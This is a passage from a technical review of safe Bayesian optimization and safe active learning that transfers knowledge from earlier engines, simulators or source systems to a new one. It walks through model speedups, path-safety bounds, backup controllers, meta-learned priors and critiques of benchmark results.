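| Two related engines, 500 source readings | 10.5 | 18.5 | 503 | 4,358 |

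On the related engines, the fast HGP was 27 times as fast as the full one, probably because HGP's covariance between source and target, K₀₁, contains only the source kernel. K₀₁ is therefore frozen too, and each trial has to recompute only L₁, which takes 220³/3, or about 3.5 million, operations. The full matrix takes 35 times as many, a ratio that fits the measured times much better.

HGP suits the shortcut because its source kernel can be learned from source data alone, leaving only the difference between the systems to fit during the run. LMC's source parameters cannot all be learned this way. With a single pattern, its source variance is w² + κ, where w is the source's weight on the shared pattern and κ is the variance that belongs to the source alone, and source data determine only the sum. For example, w² = 1 with κ = 0 fits the source data exactly as well as w² = 0.25 with κ = 0.75.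 If the second pair were frozen, the modelled correlation between source and target could never exceed 0.5, however closely the engines agreed. Li and colleagues warn that training can become unstable, and they use the shortcut only with HGP.

Freezing the source parameters means that target readings can no longer correct mistakes in them. Suppose too few source readings lead to a fitted lengthscale twice the true one. At a setting half a true lengthscale from the nearest source reading, the model gives the source function a standard deviation of 0.31 instead of 0.56. The difference term in HGP can add some uncertainty back, but its parameters have to be fitted to target readings first. Such a mistake is less likely with 500 well-spread source readings.

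### Candidates, refits and noise

Li and colleagues choose each query from a finite pool of 3,000 to 10,000 candidates. The pool can be large because the model predicts each candidate only once per query, whereas fitting repeats the factorization many times. But a finite pool can miss small safe regions. If a detached safe region covers 0.01% of the input space, a random pool of 10,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. On the engine data, they draw a new random pool for every query, so a later pool may include points from a region that an earlier one missed.

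The engine models take 13 inputs, including earlier values of the settings, because the engine's past affects its present. They are refit only at the start and after every 50 queries. If every refit took as long as the final one, refitting after each of the 200 queries would take up to an hour with the fast HGP, 28 hours with the full HGP and ten days with LMC. *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (2025) avoids this computation by training a neural network in advance, on simulated functions, to pick the queries.

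Between refits, new readings still change the predictions, but the lengthscales and correlations stay fixed. This matters most when the initial fit is poor. On the engine data, LMC at first classified too many unsafe settings as safe, and its errors fell only after the refit at query 100. Refitting more often early on makes sense, since twenty new readings double the target data at the start of the run but increase it by only a tenth at the end.

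The engineer must also decide whether the limit applies to the engine's true temperature or to the sensor reading. If a noisy reading can trigger an emergency stop, the reading is what counts, and the safety test becomes

μ(x) − β^(1/2)·√(σ²(x) + s²) ≥ T.

Li and colleagues use this stricter rule in their experiments. With a noise variance of 0.01, it makes little difference, shrinking the safe set around a single reading of 1 from 0.37 to 0.36 lengthscales. But with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, even a setting whose true value was known exactly would have to exceed the threshold by 1.

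### Paths between settings

An engine cannot jump from one setting to another, so the settings in between must be safe too. If a path crosses five stretches, each with a 2.3% risk, and their safety values are independent, the risk for the whole path is 11%.

The usual way to estimate this risk is to draw many random curves from the GP along the path and count how many cross the threshold. This is slow when the limit is strict. At a permitted risk of 0.1%, only about one curve in a thousand is unsafe, so estimating the risk to within about 10% takes around 100,000 curves.

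*Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* replaces the count with a median, which needs far fewer curves. With the threshold at 0 and a positive mean μ, the relative dip of a curve at each point is (μ − value)/μ, which reaches 1 when the curve touches the threshold. Let m be the median, over all curves, of the largest dip, and v the largest value of σ/μ along the path. A result called the Borell-TIS inequality then gives, for m ≤ 1,

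P(path unsafe) ≤ 1 − Φ((1 − m)/v).

Suppose μ is 1 and σ is 0.2 all along the path, and half the curves fall to 0.7 or lower somewhere. Then m = 0.3, and the risk is at most 1 − Φ(3.5), or about 0.02%. The calculation needs only the means and covariances along the path, so it works with either a joint model or a single-system model.

The paper tests this on the pressure in an engine's fuel rail, with a fixed amount of computing time and a permitted risk of 0.1%. Plain sampling completed 12.5 learning steps on average. Stopping the sampling as soon as the answer was clear raised that to 95, and adding the median bound raised it to 134. Most of the gain came from stopping early, but plain sampling was at a disadvantage because it had to draw about 3.3 million curves for every path.

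The number of unsafe measurements also rose, from 1.2 with plain sampling to 10.8 with the fastest method. If the GP had been accurate, 134 paths with a risk of 0.1% each would have included an unsafe one in only about one run in seven. The bound limits the risk calculated from the GP, so the actual risk can be higher when the GP predicts the engine's behavior poorly.

### The first query in a detached safe region

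The loop treats a jump to a detached safe region like any other query. But no target reading supports the first query there, so its safety depends entirely on the source data and the assumed similarity. The engineer should therefore identify such queries before the engine runs them. One way, which works for any number of inputs, is to fit a second GP to the target data alone. If its standard deviation at the proposed setting is close to the prior value of 1, the target data provide almost no information about that setting.

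The engine also has to reach the detached region. By definition, every continuous path there from the seed region crosses unsafe settings, so a correct path check would reject every path. The engineers have to start the engine inside the new region, or cross the gap before the engine can overheat. A robot that starts every trial afresh with a new controller does not have this problem.

**Stopping the run early.** The strongest protection is a mechanism that ends a bad run before it does damage. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco et al., 2021) uses one to find detached safe regions without source data. The algorithm tunes a robot's controller. It first runs SafeOpt near a controller known to be safe, then learns the states from which a known controller can still rescue the robot. It tries controllers outside the safe set only after these two steps. If the robot's state comes too close to the edge of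 the rescuable states, a backup controller takes over.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to keep upright. The algorithm used 20 trials to explore the initial safe region and 100 to learn rescuable states before it searched elsewhere. The backup controller cut short most of the trials in that search, but the algorithm found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. A competing method that only discouraged unsafe trials found a similar controller after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures. GoSafe therefore needed well over a hundred extra trials to stay safe.

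Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), in *GoSafeOpt*, remove the separate stage for learning rescuable states. If a controller completes a safe run, it would also be safe starting from any state it passed through, so every safe run supplies backups for free. During a risky trial, the system keeps going only while some stored backup satisfies

l ≥ L·(d + j).

Here l is the lower bound on that backup's safety value, L is a limit on how fast safety changes with the state, d is the distance to the stored state, and j is the farthest the system can move between two measurements. With l = 0.5, L = 1 and j = 0.1, the trial may continue up to a distance of 0.4 from the stored state.

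On a simulated robot arm, GoSafeOpt found a detached safe region that SafeOpt missed, and 99.9% of its trials were safe. The failures occurred during local exploration, not during the jumps. On the real arm, every trial was safe in three runs of 50 trials each. Sukhija and colleagues prove a safety guarantee that requires L and j to be known. The safeguard also relied partly on a related system, because they used a simulator to find suitable ranges for the kernel parameters, the margin and the distances that trigger the backup.

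On the test bench, the backup could be a fuel cut or a return to a seed setting. If the temperature rises by 20 °C per second and the cut takes half a second to work, the trigger must be at least 10 °C below the limit, which also prevents exploration of safe settings that reach those last 10 °C. The method cannot prevent damage that happens faster than the sensor can register it, such as damage from a pressure spike. It also does not cover damage that accumulates over a run, because the proof assumes that safety depends on the worst single moment.

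Early stopping and transfer would work well together, although neither GoSafe nor Li and colleagues tested the combination. GoSafe picks its distant trials by uncertainty alone, and most of them end early. Source data could identify the regions most likely to be safe, and the fuel cut would limit the damage if the data were wrong. In reinforcement learning, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) explores the related idea of ending a trial whenever a backup controller has to step in.

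If nothing can stop the engine in time, the engineer can demand more certainty by widening the margin for the first query in a region, then return to the usual margin once the region has a target reading. At a correlation of 0.9, raising the margin from 2 to 3.29 raises the required source value from 0.97 to 1.59. This keeps the algorithm out of regions where the old engine was only moderately safe, but does not slow it down in the regions it enters.

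For this one query, it is also better to ignore the entropy score, which favours uncertain settings near the edge. Suppose the source value is 0.97 at the edge of a detached region and 2.5 in the middle, and the true correlation is 0.5 instead of 0.9. The chance of being safe is then 71% at the edge and 93% in the middle.

A wider margin cannot protect against a source that is irrelevant in the new region. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the source is irrelevant, and that the setting is then as likely to be unsafe as safe. With a margin of 2, the total risk is 0.9 × 2.3% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 7%. Widening the margin to 3.29 reduces the risk to about 5%, and no margin can bring it below 5% because the second term stays the same.

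*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) instead judges safety by the upper edge of the predicted range, which lets its algorithm, HdSafeBO, reach separate safe regions. The paper argues that in many applications a fair share of random choices would be safe. But the true value has less than an even chance of lying above an upper edge. Guaranteeing 95% safety under the paper's own formula requires a negative number of standard deviations, which turns the upper edge into a lower one. A rule that keeps a true upper edge is therefore unsuitable for an engine that a single bad run could wreck.

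**Asking an expert.** An engineer can also approve the first query in each new region by hand, which interrupts an automatic run once per region. With transfer, the algorithm proposes a setting, and the expert only has to judge whether the reasons the old engine stayed cool there still apply. This is much easier than in the single-system method, where the expert has to know of every safe region in advance. The check is weak if the expert's knowledge also comes from the old engine, because the expert and the model may then make the same mistake. It is more useful if the expert draws on something the source data do not contain, such as a calculation of the new cooling system's capacity.

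Whichever safeguard the engineers use, they should refit the models right after the first reading in the new region. If they refit only every 50 queries, the algorithm could make up to 49 more queries before that reading changed the estimated similarity.

### When to stop

Li and colleagues stop after a fixed number of queries. Algorithms based on SafeOpt usually run until they can find no new safe points or no further improvement, as *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* describes. GoSafeOpt ends its local search when the remaining uncertainty falls below a set value and the safe set has stopped growing. In theory, it then tries controllers elsewhere until it has tested them all. With a pool of 10,000 engine settings, about a third of them unsafe, this could mean thousands of interrupted runs. In practice, Sukhija and colleagues cap the number of trials.

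For active learning, the corresponding rule is to stop when σ_f is small throughout the safe set and the set no longer grows. With transfer, this rule can stop the run too soon. At an emission correlation of 0.99, σ_f is 0.14 at a setting with a source reading, even if the new engine has never run near that setting. If the engineers required an accuracy of 0.15, the algorithm would count the setting as learned. To guard against this, they can reserve the last ten or so queries for settings drawn at random from the safe set, and continue the run if the prediction errors are much larger than σ_f.

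## Learning from many source systems

Suppose the carmaker has logs from twenty earlier engines instead of one. With a single source, the engineers must estimate how closely the new engine follows it from seed data that cover only one small region. The logs from twenty engines show how much engines differ at every setting they cover, including full load, before the new engine has run there.

As an illustration, take a full-load setting at which the earlier engines' safety values have a sample mean of 1.5 and a sample standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose the new engine's value comes from the same normal distribution, and the threshold is 0. If the mean and standard deviation were exact, a margin of 2 would put the lower edge at 0.5. With few engines both are uncertain, and Student's t distribution gives the wider margin that provides the same 97.7% confidence:

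| Source engines | Margin (sample standard deviations) | Lower edge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.1 | −7.05 |
| 3 | 5.23 | −1.12 |
| 5 | 3.14 | −0.07 |
| 10 | 2.43 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 2.19 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 2.09 | 0.45 |

The setting passes once there are six engines. The table cannot start at one engine, because a single value says nothing about spread.

Without assuming a normal distribution, we need more sources. If the new engine was equally likely to be any engine in the series, the chance that it is less safe at this setting than all n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1). Reducing this chance to 2.3% requires 43 source engines.

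The same fraction limits how well engineers can check that the new engine belongs with the others. They can rank all the engines by how unusual their readings in the seed region are, but the new engine would rank as the most unusual with probability 1/(n + 1) even if it did belong. With fewer than 19 source engines, even the top rank is not significant at the 5% level. The assumption that the new engine belongs is also doubtful for a series of prototypes, because designers change each new engine on purpose.

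### Learning the prior from source systems

*Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) uses data from the source systems to learn the GP's prior. It assumes that the source and target functions are independent draws from the same random process. Readings from one system may depend on each other, as they do when they come from an earlier safe optimization run.

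The source readings affect only the prior, so the GP on the new system contains just the target readings. A joint model would instead have to handle an 8,000 × 8,000 matrix for twenty sources with 400 readings each.

Two neural networks supply the prior mean and the kernel. Networks this flexible could fit twenty engines very closely and leave too little uncertainty for the twenty-first. To prevent this, the training method, F-PACOH, adds a penalty. It minimizes the average over all n sources of

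−(1/Nᵢ)·ln Z(Dᵢ) + (1/√n + 1/(n·Nᵢ))·E[ KL(learned prior ‖ plain prior) ].

Here Nᵢ is the number of readings from source i, and Z(Dᵢ) is the probability density that the learned prior assigns to those readings. The plain prior is an ordinary GP with mean zero and an RBF kernel. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The method averages it over settings drawn at random from the whole domain.

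At a single setting, if the plain prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the learned prior has mean m and standard deviation s, the divergence is

½(s² + m² − 1 − ln s²).

With m = 0, the penalty is 0.32 for s = 0.5 and 1.81 for s = 0.1, and it grows without limit as s approaches zero. Source readings can outweigh the penalty where they agree. Where there are no source readings, the penalty draws the learned prior back towards the plain one. *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space* (Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues, 2021) introduced F-PACOH to keep uncertainty high in regions that the source data do not cover.

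The weight on the penalty depends almost entirely on the number of source systems. For twenty source engines with 400 readings each, the weight is 0.224, and the second term contributes only 0.0001 of that. Ten times as many readings per engine would barely change the weight, while four times as many engines would halve it. With a single source engine, the weight is about 1.

### Choosing the plain prior

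The penalty protects the target only if the plain prior is itself cautious enough. If its lengthscale is too long or its variance too small, the safe set extends too far. Rothfuss and colleagues choose both from the source data, in two steps:

1. For each source, fit the plain GP to the first t readings and predict the rest. At each of 20 confidence levels between 80% and 100%, check that at least that share of the remaining readings falls inside the predicted interval. Repeat this for every t.
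2. Among the pairs of lengthscale and variance that pass every check, take the one with the smallest average standard deviation.

The first step is strict because, when only one reading is left to predict, that reading must fall inside even the 80% interval. A GP with exactly correct intervals would miss one time in five, so it would have about a 1% chance of passing this check on all twenty sources. The rule therefore favours intervals that are somewhat too wide, which are safer than intervals that are too narrow.

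Testing one pair on the motion system described below takes 20 × 399 = 7,980 GP fits, so Rothfuss and colleagues developed a search that needs few pairs. If a pair passes, a shorter lengthscale with a larger variance would pass too but give wider intervals, so the search discards all such pairs. If a pair fails, the search discards every pair with a longer lengthscale and a smaller variance. On the motion system it came close to the best pair after 20 trials. (For the lengthscale, this ordering is an observed regularity and not a theorem.)

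These checks apply to the plain prior, not to the learned prior used later on the target. The safety of the learned prior depends on how well the penalty works, and the evidence for that is experimental.

### Tests on simulated problems and a motion system

The complete method, SaMBO, passes the learned priors to SafeOpt or to GoOSE, a relative of SafeOpt that enlarges the safe set only towards promising settings. The first tests used two families of artificial functions with two inputs, each with 40 source tasks. Another test used a linear axis from a machine that inspects silicon wafers, with 20 source tasks that differed in how far the axis had to move in one step, from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres. The algorithm tuned three controller gains to reduce the axis's position error while limiting vibrations. The first version of the paper used a simulation of the axis, and a later version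 added the real machine.

SaMBO came close to the best safe setting much sooner than SafeOpt and GoOSE did with plain priors. No method violated a limit in any environment. In a separate test on the axis, every pair of lengthscale and variance that passed the calibration checks also gave no violations in 200 queries.

Each environment had at least four new tasks with five runs each. Runs on the same task are not independent, so they provide weaker evidence of safety than the same number of independent runs would. If an environment had only four new tasks and all were safe, the true share of new tasks with violations could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence.

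The tests also provide little evidence about detached safe regions. In one artificial family, Rothfuss and colleagues added a term to the safety function to connect most of the safe regions, so the gain there is mainly speed. The source data came from SafeOpt runs with deliberately cautious kernel parameters and contained only safe readings. An engineer would likewise need a safe way to collect data from the first twenty systems. Rothfuss and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be unsafe if there is too little source data or if the target differs systematically from the sources.

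### When a known quantity describes the difference

The learned prior does not use the step size of each task. If the new task has steps of 12 micrometres, sources with steps of 10 micrometres and 10 millimetres count equally, although the first is probably a much better guide. A task-parameter model makes such a quantity an input to the kernel:

k((x, τ), (x′, τ′)) = k_x(x, x′)·k_τ(τ, τ′),

where τ is the step size, load or mass. The correlation between two systems is then k_τ(τ, τ′), so the engineer no longer has to estimate a separate ρ for the target from its seed data.

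Suppose a motor has run with loads of 20 kg and 30 kg, and a certain controller setting had a safety value of 1.5 both times. Let k_τ be a Matérn-5/2 kernel with a lengthscale of 10 kg. With a threshold of 0 and a margin of 2, the same setting gives these predictions for other loads:

| New load | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 kg | 1.63 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 35 kg | 1.09 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
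| 40 kg | 0.65 | 0.84 | −1.02 |

The model's uncertainty is low between the two known loads. The setting barely passes the model's safety check at a load 5 kg beyond them and fails it at 40 kg. The model makes these predictions before the motor has run with the new load.

*Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021), which used a constant margin of 3, applies this approach to motion control, as does follow-up work from 2024. When conditions change and the model cannot confirm that a better setting is safe, the algorithm returns to a fallback setting known to be safe. At 40 kg, the motor would run on that fallback, and its readings would become the seed data for the new load. The engineer must establish separately that the fallback is safe at every load the machine may carry.

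The similarity assumption here is that τ captures every relevant difference between systems and that its effect is smooth. Learning the lengthscale of k_τ requires at least two sources, and two give only a rough estimate. With more, the engineer can test the assumption by leaving out one source at a time and predicting it from the rest. The most direct test is to compare two machines with the same load. If their safety values differ by more than the noise, something other than load, such as a worn bearing, is affecting them.

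### A query policy trained on simulated functions

Some researchers replace real source systems with simulated ones. Several methods train a neural network on functions drawn from a GP. The network can then supply kernel parameters or predictions for a real system without a slow fit. *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* uses such a network to choose the queries. Earlier, in *Meta-active Learning in Probabilistically-Safe Optimization*, Schrum and colleagues (2020) trained a network offline to serve as the acquisition function.

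The network, or policy, takes the readings so far and the number of queries left, and outputs the next setting. Each training step draws random pairs of functions, one emission-like and one for safety, places seed data near the centre of the domain, runs the policy's queries and adjusts the network to raise its score. With 50 pairs per step and 10,000 steps, the policy trains on about half a million simulated systems.

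For each query, the score adds up two terms:

−log p(y) − log max(γ, P(unsafe)).

The first term is large when the reading y was hard to predict, and so informative. In the second, P(unsafe) is the probability of a violation according to the simulator's own GP, and γ is 0.05. Reducing the risk below 5% doesn't increase the reward, so the policy gets no extra reward for staying at the seed data. With γ set to zero, the safety term dominated, and the queries were safer but produced a worse model.

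The score trades safety against information, whereas the usual safe set excludes any query that is too risky, however informative it is. Raising a query's risk from 5% to 20% lowers its score by log 4, or 1.39. Making its predictive standard deviation four times as large raises the score by the same amount. Training can therefore reward a risky query if it is informative enough.

This did little harm in the tests. On five problems, including engine measurements and the fuel-pressure system, more than 95% of the policy's queries were safe. The final models were about as accurate as those from GP-based safe active learning, though slightly less accurate on one artificial function and on the seven-input pressure system. The policy was 10 to 600 times faster. On the pressure system it needed less than 0.1 seconds per query, while an already accelerated GP method took 8.4 seconds.

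Training took 2.5 hours for two inputs, 4 for three and 12 for seven, on a desktop computer with one graphics card. By the paper's calculation, the policy saves as much time as its training took after 9 to 15 deployments, compared with an ordinary GP. But each of those deployments consists of five repetitions, so this takes 45 to 75 runs. The policy would save no time on a single new engine whose measurements take minutes each. It is useful when the next query has to be ready within a fraction of a second.

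The policy has no safety guarantee, and a 95% safety rate still allows 5 unsafe queries in 100. It also assumes that the target resembles the simulated functions. In the simulator, the average safety function is about 1.2 at the centre of the domain and typically falls to about −1 at the corners, so the policy is trained mostly on functions with one central safe region. For the pressure system, the researchers also adjusted the simulated lengthscales to values plausible for that machine. An engineer with twenty old engines could instead draw the training functions from a prior learned from those engines, though neither paper tests this.

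Engineers cannot show that real machines behave like the simulated functions by simulating more functions. To conclude with 95% confidence that the policy fails on fewer than 5% of real systems, they would need to test it on 59 real systems chosen at random from those they care about and see no failures.

### A guarantee for sequential control

In reinforcement learning, a controller takes a sequence of actions, each of which changes the state in which the next one starts. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a safety guarantee for a new task drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. They also assume that some single controller satisfies the constraint on every task with a margin. This controller serves the same purpose as the fallback setting in motion control.

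The algorithm trains in a simulator, where safety violations do no harm. It samples many tasks, keeps a set in which no two are nearly the same, and learns a near-optimal controller for each, plus one controller that is safe for all of them. On the new task it starts with the safe controller, then mixes in the most promising of the others with a gradually increasing probability α. If the results differ from the predicted performance of the controller being tried by more than chance and training error can explain, the algorithm drops that controller and tries the next.

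The first value of α allows for the worst case. Ignoring training error, it is

α = v / (v + 2/(1 − γ)),

where v is the safe controller's constraint value, which must not be negative, and γ is now the discount factor that gives later moments less weight. With γ = 0.9, constraint values lie between −10 and 10. If v = 5, then α = 5/25 = 0.2. Even if the new controller had the worst possible value, the mixture would have 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 and still satisfy the constraint.

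However, "mixture" here means that the algorithm picks one controller at random before each run and keeps it to the end. In one run out of five, the machine would use the controller with the value of −10. The theorem guarantees that the constraint holds on average over runs, which suits a limit on average wear or energy use but not one that must hold in every run.

The guarantee also takes an enormous number of training tasks. The first batch contains ln²(δ)/δ² of them, or about 3,590 for δ = 0.05. But the theorem holds with a probability of at least

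1 − 26δ − 9δ·ln C,

where C is the number of tasks needed to have a near match for all but a share δ of the distribution. At δ = 0.05 this is negative, so the theorem promises nothing. For a 95% guarantee with C = 10, δ has to be about 0.00107, and the first batch grows to 41 million tasks. Only a simulator can supply so many, and the real machine must then be a typical draw from the simulator's distribution.

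In return, learning on the real system can be much faster. The number of interactions needed grows in proportion to C instead of the number of possible states and actions, and Ni and Kamgarpour prove that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. The gain depends on how many ways the systems can differ. If tasks are spread evenly along d independent dimensions, C grows roughly as (1/ε)^d, where ε is how close a match must be. At ε = 0.1, C is about 10 tasks if only the load varies, but about 10,000 if load, friction, stiffness and sensor delay all vary independently.

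## What the experiments show

Li and colleagues tested transfer in safe active learning on six benchmarks and used the same safety margin for every method. The target was always a formula, a simulation or a set of recorded measurements, so no run could damage a machine.

### Six benchmarks and five methods

GEngine is the engine benchmark from earlier sections. The temperatures are normalized.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Source readings | Seed readings | Queries | Safe if | Source and target |
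|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP1D | 1 | 100 | 10 | 50 | q ≥ 0 | Random functions drawn from a joint GP |
| GP2D | 2 | 250 | 20 | 100 | q ≥ 0 | Random functions drawn from a joint GP |
| Branin | 2 | 100 | 20 | 100 | q ≥ 0 | A standard test function; the source has altered constants |
| Hartmann3 | 3 | 100 | 20 | 100 | q ≥ 0 | A standard test function; the source has altered constants |
| PEngine | 2 | 500 | 20 | 100 | temperature ≤ 1.0 | One prototype under two conditions, simulated |
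| GEngine | 13 | 500 | 20 | 200 | −1.5 ≤ temperature ≤ 0.5 | Recordings from two related engines |

Three of the five methods use a joint model: the fast HGP with frozen source parameters, the full HGP, and LMC. The fourth learns a prior from the source data, as Rothfuss and colleagues proposed, and keeps it fixed during the run. The fifth is the single-system method. All five use a margin of 2.

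Li and colleagues generated ten random problems for each of GP1D and GP2D and ran every method five times per problem. For Branin and Hartmann3, they kept the target function fixed and made five runs with each of five sources. The six benchmarks contain only 24 different target safety functions, 20 of which are random draws.

### Safe regions, safe area and model error

On the problems with one or two inputs and a known formula, Li and colleagues could compute the true safe regions on a fine grid. They counted a region as explored if at least one query fell inside it. The averages per run were:

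| Method | GP1D | GP2D | Branin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast HGP | 1.79 | 2.77 | 2 |
| Full HGP | 1.78 | 3.00 | 2 |
| LMC | 1.78 | 2.68 | 2 |
| Meta-learned prior | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Single-system method | 1 | 1.29 | 1 |

On Branin, every run with a joint model reached the second safe region, and no other run did. On GP2D, single-system runs reached an average of 1.29 safe regions. This is consistent with the distance bound, because a GP's safe set can extend across a narrow unsafe strip. The GP problems have safe regions of many sizes scattered over the domain, so some of the gaps between them are probably narrow.

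Transfer did not always succeed on GP1D. Every problem had at least two safe regions, but the runs found 1.79 on average, so at least 21% of runs found only one. The share is higher if any run found three.

On these three benchmarks, the joint models' safe sets also covered much more of the true safe area, with few false acceptances, and their prediction errors were lower. Li and colleagues measured error over the whole true safe area, including regions the single-system method never entered. This measure suits an engineer who wants a model of every safe setting, but it does not show that transfer improved the model where both methods took measurements.

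On Hartmann3 and PEngine, the single-system method eventually covered the entire safe area. The safe regions there are probably connected, and the benefit of transfer was fewer queries.

On GEngine, both HGP versions covered the safe area with far fewer queries than the single-system method, but they predicted emissions no better, and the purpose of the measurements was to model emissions. The predictions may not have improved because the seed data came from the part of the input space where the recordings are densest. Many test points probably lie there too, where the single-system method can easily reach them.

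On the Branin test function, the gains levelled off at about 100 source readings, and the joint models beat the single-system method at every amount of source data. A further test used one, three or four sources, with 20 or 30 readings from each. Three sources did much better than one, and adding ten readings per source seemed to help more than adding a fourth source.

That comparison does not separate the effect of adding sources from the effect of adding readings. Three sources with 20 readings each provide 60. Adding a fourth source raises the total to 80, and taking ten more readings from each of the original three raises it to 90. The results therefore also fit the simpler explanation that more readings help, whichever source they come from.

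### How many queries were safe

The next table gives the percentage of queries that turned out to be safe. Li and colleagues left out PEngine, where every query was safe.

| Method | GP1D | GP2D | Branin | Hartmann3 | GEngine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast HGP | 98.6 | 97.4 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 93.6 |
| Full HGP | 97.9 | 95.2 | 99.96 | 97.2 | 94.7 |
| LMC | 98.4 | 96.9 | 99.3 | 96.8 | 91.0 |
| Meta-learned prior | 97.5 | 90.5 | 100 | 84.0 | 76.5 |
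| Single-system method | 99.5 | 95.8 | 100 | 96.6 | 95.4 |

With a margin of 2 and an accurate model, each query has at most a 2.275% risk of breaking any given limit. GP2D and Hartmann3 have one limit each, and every method broke it more often than that on both.

GEngine has an upper and a lower temperature limit, so the permitted risk could be as high as 4.55%. A query reaches that figure only if it barely satisfies both limits. Because the limits are 2 apart, the prediction must be exactly halfway between them, with a standard deviation of 0.5. At a standard deviation of 0.4, the highest permitted risk is 2.4%. Li and colleagues also note that the lower limit matters only for outliers, so 2.3% is the fairer standard for most queries.

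On GEngine, 4.6% of the single-system method's queries were unsafe, about twice that standard. In a run of 200 queries, that is about 9 unsafe ones, compared with 11 for the full HGP, 13 for the fast HGP, 18 for LMC and 47 for the meta-learned prior. Picking settings at random from the recordings would give about 70.

Li and colleagues conclude that safety with transfer was comparable to that of the single-system method. On the four synthetic benchmarks, the joint models were within 1.6 percentage points of that method, sometimes above and sometimes below. On GEngine, the conclusion holds best for the full HGP, whose shortfall of 0.7 points is smaller than its standard error. The fast HGP's shortfall of 1.8 points is about three standard errors, and LMC's shortfall of 4.4 points is almost five. LMC made nearly twice as many unsafe queries as the single-system method.

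Li and colleagues report that the HGP versions did not wrongly accept a larger share of the GEngine candidates than the other methods did. But more of the HGP versions' queries were unsafe. This can happen because the algorithm tends to query uncertain candidates, which are more likely to have been wrongly accepted. An engineer who checks only the share of wrongly accepted candidates may therefore underestimate how often the machine will exceed its limit.

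In the single-system experiment by Li, Rakitsch and Zimmer, 99.2% of queries were safe, compared with 95.4% in the transfer study, but their test had only one limit and a larger share of safe settings. They also averaged over many plausible kernel parameters, whereas the transfer study used only the best-fitting ones to save computing time. The two studies cannot show which difference mattered most, but averaging is the only one an engineer could adopt.

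The meta-learned prior did badly on GEngine and rarely found a second safe region anywhere. Li and colleagues suspect this is because it had only one source, while Rothfuss and colleagues used 20 or 40 in their tests. With one source, the method cannot separate what all systems share from what is peculiar to that source. Its 76.5% result is a reason to avoid learning a prior from a single source, but is little evidence of how the method performs with 20.

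### How the choice of test cases favours transfer

Li and colleagues kept a randomly generated GP1D, GP2D or Branin problem only if the safe regions of source and target overlapped and the target had at least two such regions. This removed targets with a single safe region, where a jump elsewhere can only do harm, and targets with a safe region that the source data would have marked as unsafe. The results therefore measure how well transfer works when there is a second safe region to find and the source data indicate where it is. They do not measure how often a new system meets those conditions, and Li and colleagues do not report how many problems they discarded.

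The way they generated the GP problems suggests that this filter had a large effect. Each pair of functions is the sum of two random patterns. For each pattern, the correlation between source and target is the cosine of the angle between two randomly drawn directions, so a negative correlation is as likely as a positive one. The overall correlation at any setting is the average of the two cosines:

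ρ = (cos θ₁ + cos θ₂)/2.

Before filtering, ρ reaches 0.8, the value in the earlier worked example, in only about 7% of draws. Filtering for shared safe regions favours positively correlated pairs, which probably also helps explain why HGP did as well as LMC on data that an LMC generated.

The seed data for the GP problems came from the largest safe region that source and target share. This is less artificial than the filter, since engineers will often start a new engine at settings where the old one ran safely. But it means the first evidence about similarity always came from a region where the two systems matched on safety.

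The other sources were also favourable. For Hartmann3, the source constants differed from the target's by at most 7%. For Branin, they differed by more, up to 50% for one constant, but the filter applied there too. The noise in the synthetic readings was very small, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on functions of unit variance.

PEngine's source and target both come from one fitted LMC, and the algorithm received that model's smooth predictions as measurements. On held-out engine data, those predictions had a typical error of about 0.25 for temperature, where the limit is 1.0. The simulated engine is therefore easier to learn than the real one, which may be why no query on it was unsafe.

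None of the main tests used a misleading source, such as an old engine that stays cool at settings where the new one overheats. The tests therefore cannot show how many unsafe queries a joint model would make in that case, or how long it would take to recover.

GEngine is the most realistic of the six, because both systems are real engines and Li and colleagues did not select the pair for its safe regions. However, the algorithm could only choose from recorded measurements. The engine had already run at the settings that count as unsafe, so the test's temperature limit was one the engine could exceed without being destroyed. The 13 inputs also include earlier values of the settings, so to make a chosen measurement on a test bench, engineers would have to run the engine through the whole sequence of settings leading up to it.

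### Simulations of a laser system

Lübsen and colleagues tested safe Bayesian optimization with several simulators on a model of the European XFEL, a research facility that produces very short X-ray flashes. Its lasers must stay closely synchronized despite vibrations and changes in temperature and humidity. The model is a chain of lasers, each with a controller that has two adjustable gains. The algorithm had to minimize the synchronization error without letting it exceed 30.

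The target, which stood in for the real system, was a simulation. Two other simulations, with altered models of the disturbances, served as the sources. For every evaluation of the target, the algorithm also made 15 evaluations of the sources, where exceeding the limit did no harm.

In the first test, with two lasers, Lübsen and colleagues ran the optimization 20 times at each level of alteration, drawing new alterations every time. The more the sources differed from the target, the more target evaluations the algorithm needed, because their best settings no longer coincided. It still found the optimum at every level. In the second test, with five lasers and alterations of up to 10%, the algorithm found better settings with fewer target evaluations than two methods that used no simulator data: a variant of SafeOpt and a line-search method developed for this facility.

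The gradual slowdown is encouraging, but the sources were only mildly wrong. They used the same equations as the target with different numbers, whereas a real simulator may leave out an effect altogether. Lübsen and colleagues report the best value found and the number of evaluations, but not the number of limit violations. As explained earlier, no theorem covers the margin they used. The tests are therefore stronger evidence for the claim that simulators speed up optimization than for any claim about safety. Lübsen and colleagues planned a later test on the real laser system.

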